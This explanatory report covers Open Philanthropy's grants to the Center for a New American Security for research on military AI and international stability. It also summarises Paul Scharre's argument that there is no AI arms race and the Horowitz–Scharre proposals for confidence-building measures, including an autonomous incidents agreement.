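# Open Philanthropy's later grants to the Center for a New American Security for research on AI and international stability

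## The grants: dates, amounts and stated purposes

Between 2020 and 2025 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended five grants for work on artificial intelligence to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank in Washington. The first was a planning grant of $24,350 to work out which projects might be worth funding, and the last was $8,324,325 over three years. The early grants dealt largely with military uses of AI and with international stability, a condition in which rival states are unlikely to start or escalate a war by accident, by misreading each other or out of fear that the other side will strike first. From 2022 the grants had a much broader stated purpose, AI policy and governance.

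Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, five months after the last of these grants. It chooses causes, investigates possible grants and advises donors on where to give. According to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), for most of its history it worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for a single foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) put the money that later came from other donors at more than $100 million in 2024 and more than double that in 2025 up to November. The organisation wanted a name that outsiders would not confuse with Good Ventures.

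Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, and it has no staff of its own. The grant records describe Open Philanthropy as having "recommended" a sum because it did not provide the money itself. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both published entries for the same grants, often in nearly the same words.

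CNAS is a nonprofit that works on US national security and defence policy. Founders Pledge, another of its funders, calls it "bipartisan" in *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response*. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, a compilation of US tax filings, lists Good Ventures as CNAS's largest donor, with $3.45 million of the $12.2 million recorded between 2019 and 2024, ahead of the Smith Richardson Foundation ($2.1 million) and Carnegie Corporation of New York ($1.2 million). Only tax-exempt organisations file these forms, so the total excludes money from governments and ordinary companies. In 2026, the US Defense Department announced limits on its institutional ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*.

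### What a grant entry contains

Good Ventures' *Grants Database* held 2,289 grants in November 2025. Each entry lists a title, recipient, topic, month of award and amount, and most of the CNAS entries link to a page with a few sentences on the grant's purpose. Open Philanthropy's versions of these pages sometimes add the grant investigator, the staff member who looked into the grant. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* records a grant of $116,744, awarded in October 2020 for work by Paul Scharre of CNAS on AI and security, and lists Luke Muehlhauser as the investigator. Muehlhauser reviewed the page but did not write it, and CNAS staff also reviewed it before publication.

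These details show who got how much, when and roughly for what. They don't include a budget, a list of the papers or meetings the money was meant to produce, or any later assessment of the work. They also give no reasons for making the five AI grants. Open Philanthropy wrote a paragraph of reasons for a $260,000 grant to CNAS in 2017, but only two sentences, neither of them a reason, for a grant 32 times as large in 2025. Coefficient Giving's general explanation for the change is that staff published notes from nearly every conversation with experts in its early years, but "that kind of radical transparency didn't scale well" as the organisation grew.

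### The five AI grants

| Grant | Award date | Amount | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Projects | October 2020 | $24,350 | Not given | Planning grant to explore possible projects on AI governance |
| AI and Security Projects | October 2020 | $116,744 | Not given | Work by Paul Scharre on AI and security |
| Risks from Militarized AI | September 2021 | $101,187 | 18 months | A working group on reducing risks from military uses of AI |
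| Work on AI Governance | July 2022 | $5,149,398 (at first $4,816,710) | Three years | AI policy and governance |
| AI Security and Stability Program | June 2025 | $8,324,325 | Three years | AI policy and governance |

Good Ventures' database confirms that the largest grant was made in June 2025. The date of the planning grant is less certain. Open Philanthropy named Muehlhauser as the grant's investigator, and his post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists two CNAS grants under 2020, both marked "for Scharre". The planning grant is almost certainly one of them, which would date it to 2020. Third-party copies of the grants data give the month as October. If that is right, Open Philanthropy made the planning grant and the $116,744 grant in the same month, so it probably did not wait for the planning results before funding Scharre's projects.

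The database lists no grant from 2026, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Its newest awards date from June 2025, and Coefficient Giving's new site has replaced the central database with a set of featured grants for each fund.

The 2021 grant has the most specific purpose of the five. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes a working group of technical and policy experts from the US, Russia, China and Europe that would look into confidence-building measures. These are steps that states take to lower the risk of unintended conflict, such as notification, transparency or agreed rules of conduct. The grant was small, at about $67,000 a year.

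The July 2022 grant, made ten months later, was much larger. Open Philanthropy first listed it at $4,816,710. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* now lists $5,149,398, with a note that the amount changed in April 2024. The note gives no reason for the extra $332,688 (about 7%), and the revised entry omits the old figure, so older accounts of the grant may give a different amount without being wrong.

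The five grants total $13,716,004. The three from 2020 and 2021 account for $242,281 (1.8%) and the 2025 grant for 61%. Over their three-year terms, the 2022 grant averages about $1.72 million a year and the 2025 grant about $2.77 million, a rise of 62%. The 2025 grant is the third largest of the twenty newest awards in Good Ventures' database. It is about three times the $2.8 million in general support that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) received in the same month.

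Actual payments were less evenly spread than the yearly averages. According to tax filings compiled by Grantable, Good Ventures paid CNAS $1,533,869 in 2023 and $1,918,660 in 2024, both for AI policy and governance. The difference, $384,791, is close to the April 2024 increase, perhaps because the extra money was paid that year. These figures leave out $1,696,869 of the 2022 grant, and the compilation lists no payment from Good Ventures to CNAS before 2023. The remainder may have been paid in 2025, after the filings end, or through another legal entity.

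The timing of the grants matters when connecting the money to particular publications. Scharre's article against the idea of an AI arms race and his report with Michael Horowitz on confidence-building measures both appeared in 2021, when the recorded AI grants to CNAS since 2020 totaled less than $250,000. More than 98% of the money came later, for a purpose so broad that it could cover almost any CNAS work on AI policy.

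### Earlier grants to CNAS, and one on COVID-19

Open Philanthropy had supported CNAS before 2020. In August 2017 it recommended $260,000 for outreach by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. According to Good Ventures' *CNAS — Technological Risks and National Security*, Danzig would finish a manuscript on the risks that advanced technology poses for the US government, host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. This is the only one of these grants for which Open Philanthropy gave reasons. It agreed with Danzig that the national security community should spend more time on emergent risks and on accidents with increasingly sophisticated technology, and thought his experience made him a good person to tell them so.

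The manuscript became *Technology Roulette*, a report on managing the risk of losing control of advanced technologies. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* records a further grant of $400,352, made in September 2018 so that Danzig could keep presenting the report's ideas to US officials and also present them to national security leaders abroad.

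The two Danzig grants are not completely distinct from the later five. Open Philanthropy placed both under global catastrophic risks in general, and the 2017 work covered biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as AI, but in his post Muehlhauser roughly guesses that both were more than 90% AI governance. Including them makes seven AI grants to CNAS, worth $14,376,356. They can still be treated separately because they paid for one man's outreach and came before Scharre's projects and the programme that CNAS later built. The $250,000 grant of March 2021 is easier to exclude, because it paid for a report on lessons from the pandemic and Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Strategic Lessons from COVID-19* places it under biosecurity.

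### The funder's reasoning

The nearest substitute for the argument missing from the five entries is Muehlhauser's post, written while Joe Biden was president-elect, which covers all of the funder's AI governance work up to then. He starts with a precedent from 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force that reported on the danger. Ash Carter and his co-authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill later that year to help the successor states decommission their stockpiles. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

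Muehlhauser uses the story to show that technology governance can have a very large effect. He adds in a footnote that he does not mean that AI risks resemble loose nuclear weapons, or that "aggressive AI arms control measures should be an urgent priority". The 2021 working group is consistent with that caveat, since confidence-building measures require much less of states than arms control does. A grant to a Washington think tank could plausibly follow the route in the story, from a foundation to outside experts to people in office.

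The aim was to improve the odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI", which Muehlhauser defines as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution. Such software need not be generally intelligent. In his example, the US and Russia use narrow, limited systems to automate key parts of nuclear command and control, and this becomes the primary cause of an unintended nuclear war. He hopes this is very unlikely and says it may not be typical of the catastrophes the funder would concentrate on. The scenario would worry a defence analyst as much as a funder concerned with the distant future. Open Philanthropy was also willing to fund work on immediate problems by people with no interest in transformative AI.

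Open Philanthropy found it hard to choose intermediate goals. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe, for example, might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might favour AI development in states with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser calls this doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm "sign uncertainty", and he calculates its effect on a grant's value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the chance of achieving nothing is instead 40%, and there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units. The cost per unit doubles to $50,000, even though the chance of success is still 40%. Open Philanthropy's "hits-based giving" accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large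 successes, but it has much less room for grants that might do harm than for grants that achieve nothing.

Grants to a defence think tank seem fairly exposed to this problem. Helping rival armed forces avoid accidents looks safe enough, but CNAS also works on US-China competition, including a project for which Carnegie Corporation gave it $505,000 in 2024. Advice on how to compete could reduce the risk of war or sharpen the rivalry. The CNAS entries contain nothing on how Open Philanthropy weighed this.

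Because of sign uncertainty, Muehlhauser's post favours research into which goals are worth pursuing, along with work on a few goals the funder already thought were good, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in AI systems. He also favours building up the field's people and institutions, and giving governments better advice, especially on technology competition between great powers. CNAS is not among his examples, but it fits best under advice to governments. He had no concrete list of goals to publish because the funder's expectations were still "in a great deal of flux". There may be no cost-effectiveness estimate for the CNAS grants either. Coefficient Giving (2025) explains that where the ultimate goal is hard to measure, staff find formal estimates for single grants less useful and rely more on qualitative comparison and ranking.

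### Parallel planning grants

Other security institutions also received exploratory money at this time. In September 2020 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, received a planning grant, and Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) received $67,000 from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Center for Strategic and International Studies — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition* puts the CSIS grant at $118,307 after an update in May 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel LLC — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition* lists a $25,000 contract with Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel, a consulting firm of former senior US officials. These three awards and the CNAS planning grant total $234,657. Muehlhauser was the investigator for all four.

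The stated purposes of the CSIS, CISAC and Rice, Hadley awards use almost the same words, "to explore possible projects related to AI accident risk and technology competition". Open Philanthropy probably chose this problem itself and paid people with standing in national security to suggest what could be done about it, since three institutions are unlikely to have arrived at the same phrase separately. The problem is also close to what Open Philanthropy had liked in Danzig's work three years earlier. The CNAS planning grant had a less specific purpose, "AI governance", so it may have been part of the same search or may only have come at the same time. Staff time may also explain why the grants came so close together. Muehlhauser writes that yearly spending depended on how much time staff could give to the area and on which opportunities they happened to find, and 17 of the 37 grants on his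 list date from 2020.

A planning grant of this size lets a funder see what an institution would propose before committing much larger sums. Open Philanthropy later recommended $365,361 to CISAC for work on hypothetical scenarios involving AI and strategic stability, and described this as following its September 2020 support. The CNAS grants grew far more, but their link to the 2020 planning grant is an inference. Neither the 2021 entry nor the 2022 entry mentions the planning grant, and Good Ventures traces the 2025 grant back only to July 2022.

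## Scharre's argument that there is no AI arms race

The Texas National Security Review published Paul Scharre's article *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* on 29 June 2021. According to a closing note, "grants from Open Philanthropy and Carnegie Corporation of New York" helped make the article possible, but the note doesn't identify the grants. Open Philanthropy's October 2020 grant for Scharre's work seems the most likely source, judging by its purpose and timing, though the planning grant could also have contributed. Scharre adapted parts of the article from his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapons and Stability*, so some of the reasoning may not have depended on either funder.

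### Why Scharre rejects the term

Both opponents and supporters of military AI had used the phrase "arms race". AI and robotics researchers warned in a 2015 open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's acquisition chief, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre first objects that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Like electricity and the internal combustion engine, it has uses in many industries. Countries may well race to adopt it, and the stakes could be high. Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7%. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% in 1900, and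 by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. Military power followed economic power, and Scharre thinks the more consequential gains from AI may also come from civilian rather than military uses.

This doesn't by itself show that there is no arms race, because armed forces can race to put a general-purpose technology into weapons, and Scharre grants that many are working on it. So he needs a definition of an arms race, which he takes from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Wallace's definition requires two or more states to raise military spending at abnormal rates at the same time because of their rivalry, not domestic pressures. The states must also have heavily interdependent foreign and defence policies and roughly comparable capabilities.

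Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about rivalry and capability, but he thinks they don't meet the one about spending. Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and wrote that in an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 to 25%. Scharre notes that other scholars use different thresholds or no clear number, but that rapid growth above normal levels is a common criterion. His historical examples are the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War.

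Scharre relies on a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for US defence research and development on AI in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of a defence budget of over $700 billion. He calls such estimates crude, because AI systems are much harder to count than ships or missiles. Including private investment would make the total far larger, but most of that investment does not go into weapons.

### The security dilemma and the speed of war

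Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma. Robert Jervis used the term in 1978 for cases where the steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe. Charles Glaser later pointed out that this isn't obviously bad, since a less secure rival may be easier to deter. But if the rival responds, both states may spend heavily and end up with the same balance of power or a more dangerous one. Glaser also argues that arming is sometimes rational even when a rival will arm in return.

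A security dilemma alone does not show that restraint would be better, so Scharre has to explain how competition in AI could leave everyone worse off. He cites poison gas as a precedent. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French research, and both sides suffered more without gaining much military advantage.

With AI, speed could lead to a similar result. Scharre thinks that, given the limits of AI in 2021, people and machines together would make the best decisions, but machines alone are faster. An army might let machines make decisions it would rather leave to its officers, because its opponent already does. In 2016, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the US would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

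Each step could be sensible for the state that takes it. Together, the steps might lead to what American writers call "hyperwar" and some Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity", where combat moves too fast for people to direct. Political leaders could then struggle to limit or end a war because their own forces would act faster than they could decide.

Scharre's analogy is high-frequency trading, in which programs trade within milliseconds. It has contributed to "flash crashes", sudden and severe price movements. Financial regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator could impose a pause on states. The analogy is good evidence that competing automated systems can produce results none of their owners wanted, but weaker evidence that armies will let this happen, because commanders want control of their forces, as Scharre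 himself says. In 2021 machines had this kind of control only in narrow areas, such as defending ships and bases against incoming missiles.

Scharre is willing to call this competition an "arms race in speed", in the biological sense of predators and prey evolving against each other without either gaining a lasting advantage. His denial of an AI arms race therefore concerns only spending and is narrower than his title suggests.

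### Cutting corners on testing

The other danger is a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries field AI systems before testing them properly. Machine learning creates new ways for systems to fail, and in 2017 the JASON group, which advises the Defense Department on science, described deep neural networks as immature in reliability, accountability and resistance to attack. Militaries also tolerate more accidents than most employers could. Accidents caused nearly 32% of deaths among US service members from 2006 to 2020.

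Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of "vortex ring state", in which a rotor descends into its own downwash and loses lift. This later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

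The Osprey case shows that an armed service will skip tests when it is short of time. The pressure the manager described came from a budget deadline, so the case doesn't show that a foreign rival causes the shortage. As evidence that competition itself has an effect, Scharre cites accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots, where companies were rushing to beat each other to market. Even there, he says only that competition "may have played a role".

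A slow bureaucracy offers little protection against rushed decisions. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. The Pentagon's top acquisition official later called this "acquisition malpractice".

### What Scharre wanted governments to do

A state can carry out most of Scharre's remedies alone. The most important in the near term is better test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks a military system should pass before armed forces field it. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, judged the Defense Department's processes "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Better testing would be worthwhile even if no rival copied it, because it also makes weapons more effective.

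He also recommends costly signals, such as investment in safety research or testing facilities. These are more convincing than statements of concern because a government that only wanted to look careful would be less likely to pay for them. Scharre says states should avoid claims of an "AI arms race", which give others a reason to take shortcuts. He also wants them to look for cooperative steps, including confidence-building measures, though he says there is no guarantee that Russia and China would engage in good faith. He still wants the US to compete in military AI, but to keep these risks in view.

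### Does the spending test work?

The test Scharre borrows from Wallace was almost certain to give a negative result for AI in 2021. If the US had doubled its $5 billion in AI spending in a single year, its $700 billion budget would have grown by only 0.7%. With all other spending flat, AI spending would have had to double five years in a row before the total grew by more than 10% in a year. By then it would have reached $160 billion, nearly a fifth of the budget. An intense contest over a cheap technology could therefore go on for years without meeting the test.

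Measuring AI spending alone has the opposite problem, because spending on almost any new technology grows quickly from a small base. Wallace wanted to separate arms races from ordinary modernisation, and applying a 10% threshold to a single technology would make the two hard to tell apart.

The American figures are also much larger now. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, 42% more than in 2026, which implies a 2026 budget of about $1.06 trillion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the request would raise funding for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. The table compares several growth rates with Wallace's threshold. Unlike his figures, these rates are not adjusted for inflation.

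| What is measured | Growth | Against Wallace's 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US defence request for 2027 | 42% | Far above |
| The $1.15 trillion requested through ordinary appropriations, against the whole 2026 budget | About 9% | Just below |
| Defence AI spending, if it rose from $5 billion in 2020 to 1% of the 2026 budget | About 13% a year | Just above |
| Funding requested for the autonomous warfare group | About 240-fold | Not a meaningful comparison |

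The group's increase alone would raise the whole defence budget by about 5%, roughly the growth Wallace expected in a normal year. A contest over autonomous weapons could now be large enough for his test to detect.

But these are requests. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that $350 billion of the total depends on reconciliation, a special procedure that lets a simple Senate majority pass budget measures. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that most of the autonomous warfare money depends on it too. Not all of the money is for AI, either. Jay Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, described $53.6 billion of the request as covering "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics". Many military drones are remotely piloted and contain little AI.

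The 1% in the table comes from Scharre, who in 2025 attributed it to work Bloomberg had done "a couple years ago". It may be the 2020 estimate rounded up, in which case the 13% growth rate is meaningless. He added that the Defense Department had no good internal figure.

In February 2026, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the military wants to buy, but they don't give a yearly total for AI to compare with the American one. Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides, caused by rivalry, so the US figures alone could not prove an arms race even if Congress approved all of the money. Scharre's 2021 conclusion holds under the definition he chose, but his $5 billion figure is too old and too narrow to support the same conclusion in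 2026.

### The dispute over the word "race"

Others had objected to the idea of an AI arms race before Scharre. Heather Roff did so in 2019, and that December Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, asked what the competitors were racing towards, since machine learning is a collection of methods with no obvious way to "win". They wanted the US to lead in AI but feared that the arms race idea would make it harder to share data and software with China, or to talk about AI in nuclear command. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis adds that AI competition is hard to measure. Analysts could count battleships and missiles, but there are so many AI statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that a careful selection can support any story.

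More recent critics object to the word "race" as well as the phrase "arms race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that there is no finish line and that a leader's advances help its pursuers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making equipment have lasted for decades, but think AI knowledge leaks more easily. They also doubt that self-improving AI would give one country a durable lead, because hardware and electricity would still limit growth. The Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* likewise rejects the idea of a single finish line and a single victor. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compare the American alarm over DeepSeek in January 2025 with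 the reaction to Sputnik.

Arbel and Tokson share Scharre's fear that talk of an AI arms race could be self-fulfilling. It can create a security dilemma if each government treats the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and responds to it.

By contrast, Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to bring a "profound reordering of the determinants of global military power" and thinks much depends on whether the US and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence industries. These claims are about the stakes, so Scharre, whose argument is about spending, could accept nearly all of them and still reject the term "arms race".

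US officials have moved firmly towards describing AI as a race. The White House called its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed an AI strategy memo, which the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name for itself, published under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes him as writing "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and "speed wins". Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, found the words "In the AI arms race" on the memo's fifth page, in a passage on system architecture. She complains that the memo presents the race as a settled fact without any argument for it.

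Hegseth also wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. He set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless it is written into law. That could include the department's own testing rules. Hegseth's reasoning is close to what Scharre, in his warning about testing, feared race language would encourage, though this is not evidence that anyone has skipped a test.

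### What Scharre says now

Scharre still rejected the label in October 2025, when he told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that military AI was "clearly not an arms race" in the precise academic sense. He said that AI, at 1% of the defence budget, was not even a priority, whatever senior officials said. He called the contest an "adoption competition", arguing that American laboratories might be six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but that this lead means little if the US military is five or ten years behind the frontier in using AI. He repeated his warnings about an arms race in speed and about a "flash war" that nobody could pause.

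Scharre does use the word "race". *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, a critical essay in the Journal of Democracy, quotes his book *Four Battlegrounds* on a "race . . . to lead in AI" and says that he "carefully sidesteps" the term "arms race" while urging the US to compete harder. The criticism has some force, because the distinction might not reassure a Chinese official who read the book. The Center for a New American Security is less careful than he is. In 2025 it published a commentary titled *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, and it lists a Scharre interview from that December as *Defense One Radio, Ep. 200: Paul Scharre Explains the Global AI Arms Race*, though the broadcaster may have chosen the title.

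The larger change is in his emphasis. In 2021 Scharre criticised officials for stressing speed, but in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, June 2026) he worried mostly that the US military was too slow. He writes of a "supposed 'AI race'" with China and sees "essentially technological parity", but he also wants policies that would give the US a small lead in "what will be a constant race". He calls for a wartime approach of swift iteration and counts Hegseth's board among several "welcome moves to speed up the Pentagon".

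The two positions are compatible. The 2021 article favoured adopting AI for defence, and in 2026 Scharre still calls for guardrails, training and proper testing, and warns that speed alone won't be enough. But he also wants tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, to slow its progress. That is the kind of measure that makes one state safer by making another less safe, and he writes little in the essay about how Beijing might respond.

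## Horowitz and Scharre's confidence-building measures for military AI

CNAS published *AI and International Stability*, by Horowitz and Scharre, on 12 January 2021, five months before Scharre's arms race article appeared. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist who directs Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The report lists 13 possible confidence-building measures (CBMs) that rival states could use to address the dangers of military AI, and it gives drawbacks for most of them. Horowitz and Scharre offered the measures as "preliminary concepts" for study and did not advocate any of them.

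The report drew on workshops in Washington, at Oxford and Stanford universities and online in 2019 and 2020. Its funding note credits only a grant from Carnegie Corporation of New York. Scharre named Carnegie again at an event that March, according to a transcript from CNAS (2021). The only person from Open Philanthropy named in the report is Luke Muehlhauser, the investigator for its CNAS grants, whom Horowitz and Scharre thank as one of three reviewers.

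The workshops had begun before Open Philanthropy made its October 2020 grants, and Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) had already argued for CBMs that September in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. The report has a personal connection to Open Philanthropy, but no record shows that it came out of the grants. The CBM working group that Open Philanthropy funded came eight months later.

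### What can go wrong in a crisis

Horowitz and Scharre thought fears of an arms race were "overblown", but they worried, as Scharre did in his article, about the speed of war and pressure to skip testing. They also described problems that could arise even with a well-tested weapon.

Machine learning systems can be brittle, working well in familiar conditions but failing badly when conditions change, and a crisis is unfamiliar almost by definition. A human officer can make sense of an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas a machine follows its programming even when the rules no longer suit the situation. A commander who sends autonomous craft into disputed waters is therefore committed to choices that someone made before knowing what the crisis would look like.

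Commanders may also be unable to recall an autonomous drone. Armed forces want autonomy partly so that a drone can continue its mission after losing contact with its operators. If political leaders agree a ceasefire while contact is lost, their own drones could break it. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had made peace but before the news reached them.

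Autonomous systems also create doubt about intent. When one fires on a ship, the other side has to guess whether a leader ordered the shot, the software malfunctioned, or it worked as programmed in a situation its designers hadn't foreseen.

Horowitz and Scharre admit that human forces cause all of these problems too, but they argue that autonomy would make them worse. The evidence for that was thin in 2021. They point to drone incidents in the East China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz, which show that uncrewed craft get into confrontations but provide little evidence about the effects of autonomy. None of the incidents started a war. Governments may even find it easier to overlook the loss of an uncrewed aircraft than the death of a pilot.

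### The Cold War record

Confidence-building measures depend on a shared interest in avoiding fighting by mistake, which even states prepared to fight each other may have. Horowitz and Scharre take four types of measure from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins: sharing information, allowing inspections and observers, setting "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting the readiness or operations of forces. In arms control, by contrast, states agree to give up certain weapons or ways of using them.

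The idea of confidence-building measures became prominent after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In June 1963 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972, after five years of negotiation, they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, with rules on dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, ways for ships to communicate their presence, and regular consultations. In the CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre refer to the agreement's "perceived success" in preventing escalation. But five years later, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz judged that it had reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

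Later agreements had mixed results. India and China had several CBMs for their disputed border, but their troops still fought there in 2020. Both sides mostly avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and this probably kept deaths down. The US and China signed agreements on encounters between their ships and aircraft in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued.

These cases suggest a limit on what any CBM for AI could do. A hotline or notification can correct a misunderstanding, but it can't do much about a state that deliberately harasses its rival's ships to press a territorial claim. Horowitz and Scharre see a similar difficulty in cyberspace, where the major powers don't clearly share an interest in restraint and couldn't agree on basic definitions.

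### Talks, norms and codes of conduct

Four of the 13 proposals concern ways of reaching agreement rather than particular weapons. States could publish principles for their own use of AI, as the Pentagon did in 2020 when it committed to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Publishing them signals caution to other countries and gives officials something to cite when they argue for caution at home. But a government that ignores its own principles loses credibility and may also discredit the norm.

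Track II dialogues, in which non-official experts from different countries meet, were already under way in 2021. They are low-risk because they don't commit governments to anything, which also limits what they can achieve. They are useful for building trust and trying out ideas, and some participants may later take government jobs.

Direct talks between armed forces could do more. If one side sent an autonomous vehicle into a contested area, the other could ask privately how the vehicle would behave, with less pressure to look tough than in a public exchange. But the two sides most need such talks when they trust each other least, and that distrust makes the talks hardest to hold.

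A code of conduct would put shared principles in writing, even if it had no legal force. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a vague code could reduce momentum for anything more specific, while arguments over detail could lead countries to set up rival forums, as arguably happened with cyber norms. A country that held back because it trusted the code would be exposed if others cheated. They think this might worry democracies most, since democracies are often more likely to keep the agreements they sign.

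### An incidents agreement for machines

The most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", a modern counterpart to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. A hypothetical example shows how it might work.

Suppose country A sends an armed boat with no crew into waters that country B also claims. The boat's software treats any vessel that ignores a warning and comes within 500 metres as an attacker. A patrol from B approaches to inspect the boat, as it would a fishing vessel, and misses the warning because it is listening on another channel. At 450 metres the boat opens fire and kills two sailors. The software has worked as designed, but nobody in A's government wanted this. A says it was an accident, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. A has lost its radio link to the boat and can't recall it. B must either leave an armed machine where it is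 or sink it, and A may treat the sinking as a new attack.

Now suppose the two countries have an incidents agreement. A tells B in advance that armed uncrewed boats will be in the area, and the boats broadcast what they are. Patrols keep a kilometre away. The boats may fire only if someone fires at them first, which Horowitz and Scharre call a "shoot-second posture". B's captain knows how to avoid being fired on. If a boat fires anyway, B's radar and video recordings show that it broke the rule, and officers on both sides can discuss it at once on a hotline. B still can't be certain that it was an accident, but A can make its explanation more believable by admitting the breach and withdrawing the boats it can still reach.

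B can check these rules without seeing A's software, because outsiders can see how close a boat came and who fired first. An agreement about the code itself would be very hard to verify, because A would not want to show it to a rival and could change it after an inspection. Being able to check matters because, as an article in Lawfare explains, states can lie more easily about technology that gives little evidence of their plans, and more easily still when there are no rules of the road. However, good behaviour in peacetime is weak evidence of behaviour in wartime, since A could load different software the day a war began.

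The rules also would not cover every case. B could tow the boat away without firing a shot, much as China seized a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016. A would then be tempted to let its boats defend themselves against capture, and the shoot-second rule would start to weaken.

Horowitz and Scharre draw a similar warning from submarines. For centuries, European "prize law" governed how warships and privateers far from home could attack other ships, and required them to protect the crews. A submarine could follow these rules only by surfacing, where it was easy to sink. In the First World War the advantage of breaking the rules was too great, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A boat that broadcasts its position gives up little in peacetime, but in a war it would make itself easier to attack. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that an incidents agreement would work best in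 peacetime.

The ideal rule would be one that a state harms itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Even without an agreement, a state could announce how its own machines will behave, just as a driver might announce that he will keep to the right and suggest that others do the same. The broader idea also drew some Chinese interest. In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures with the US that would include military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

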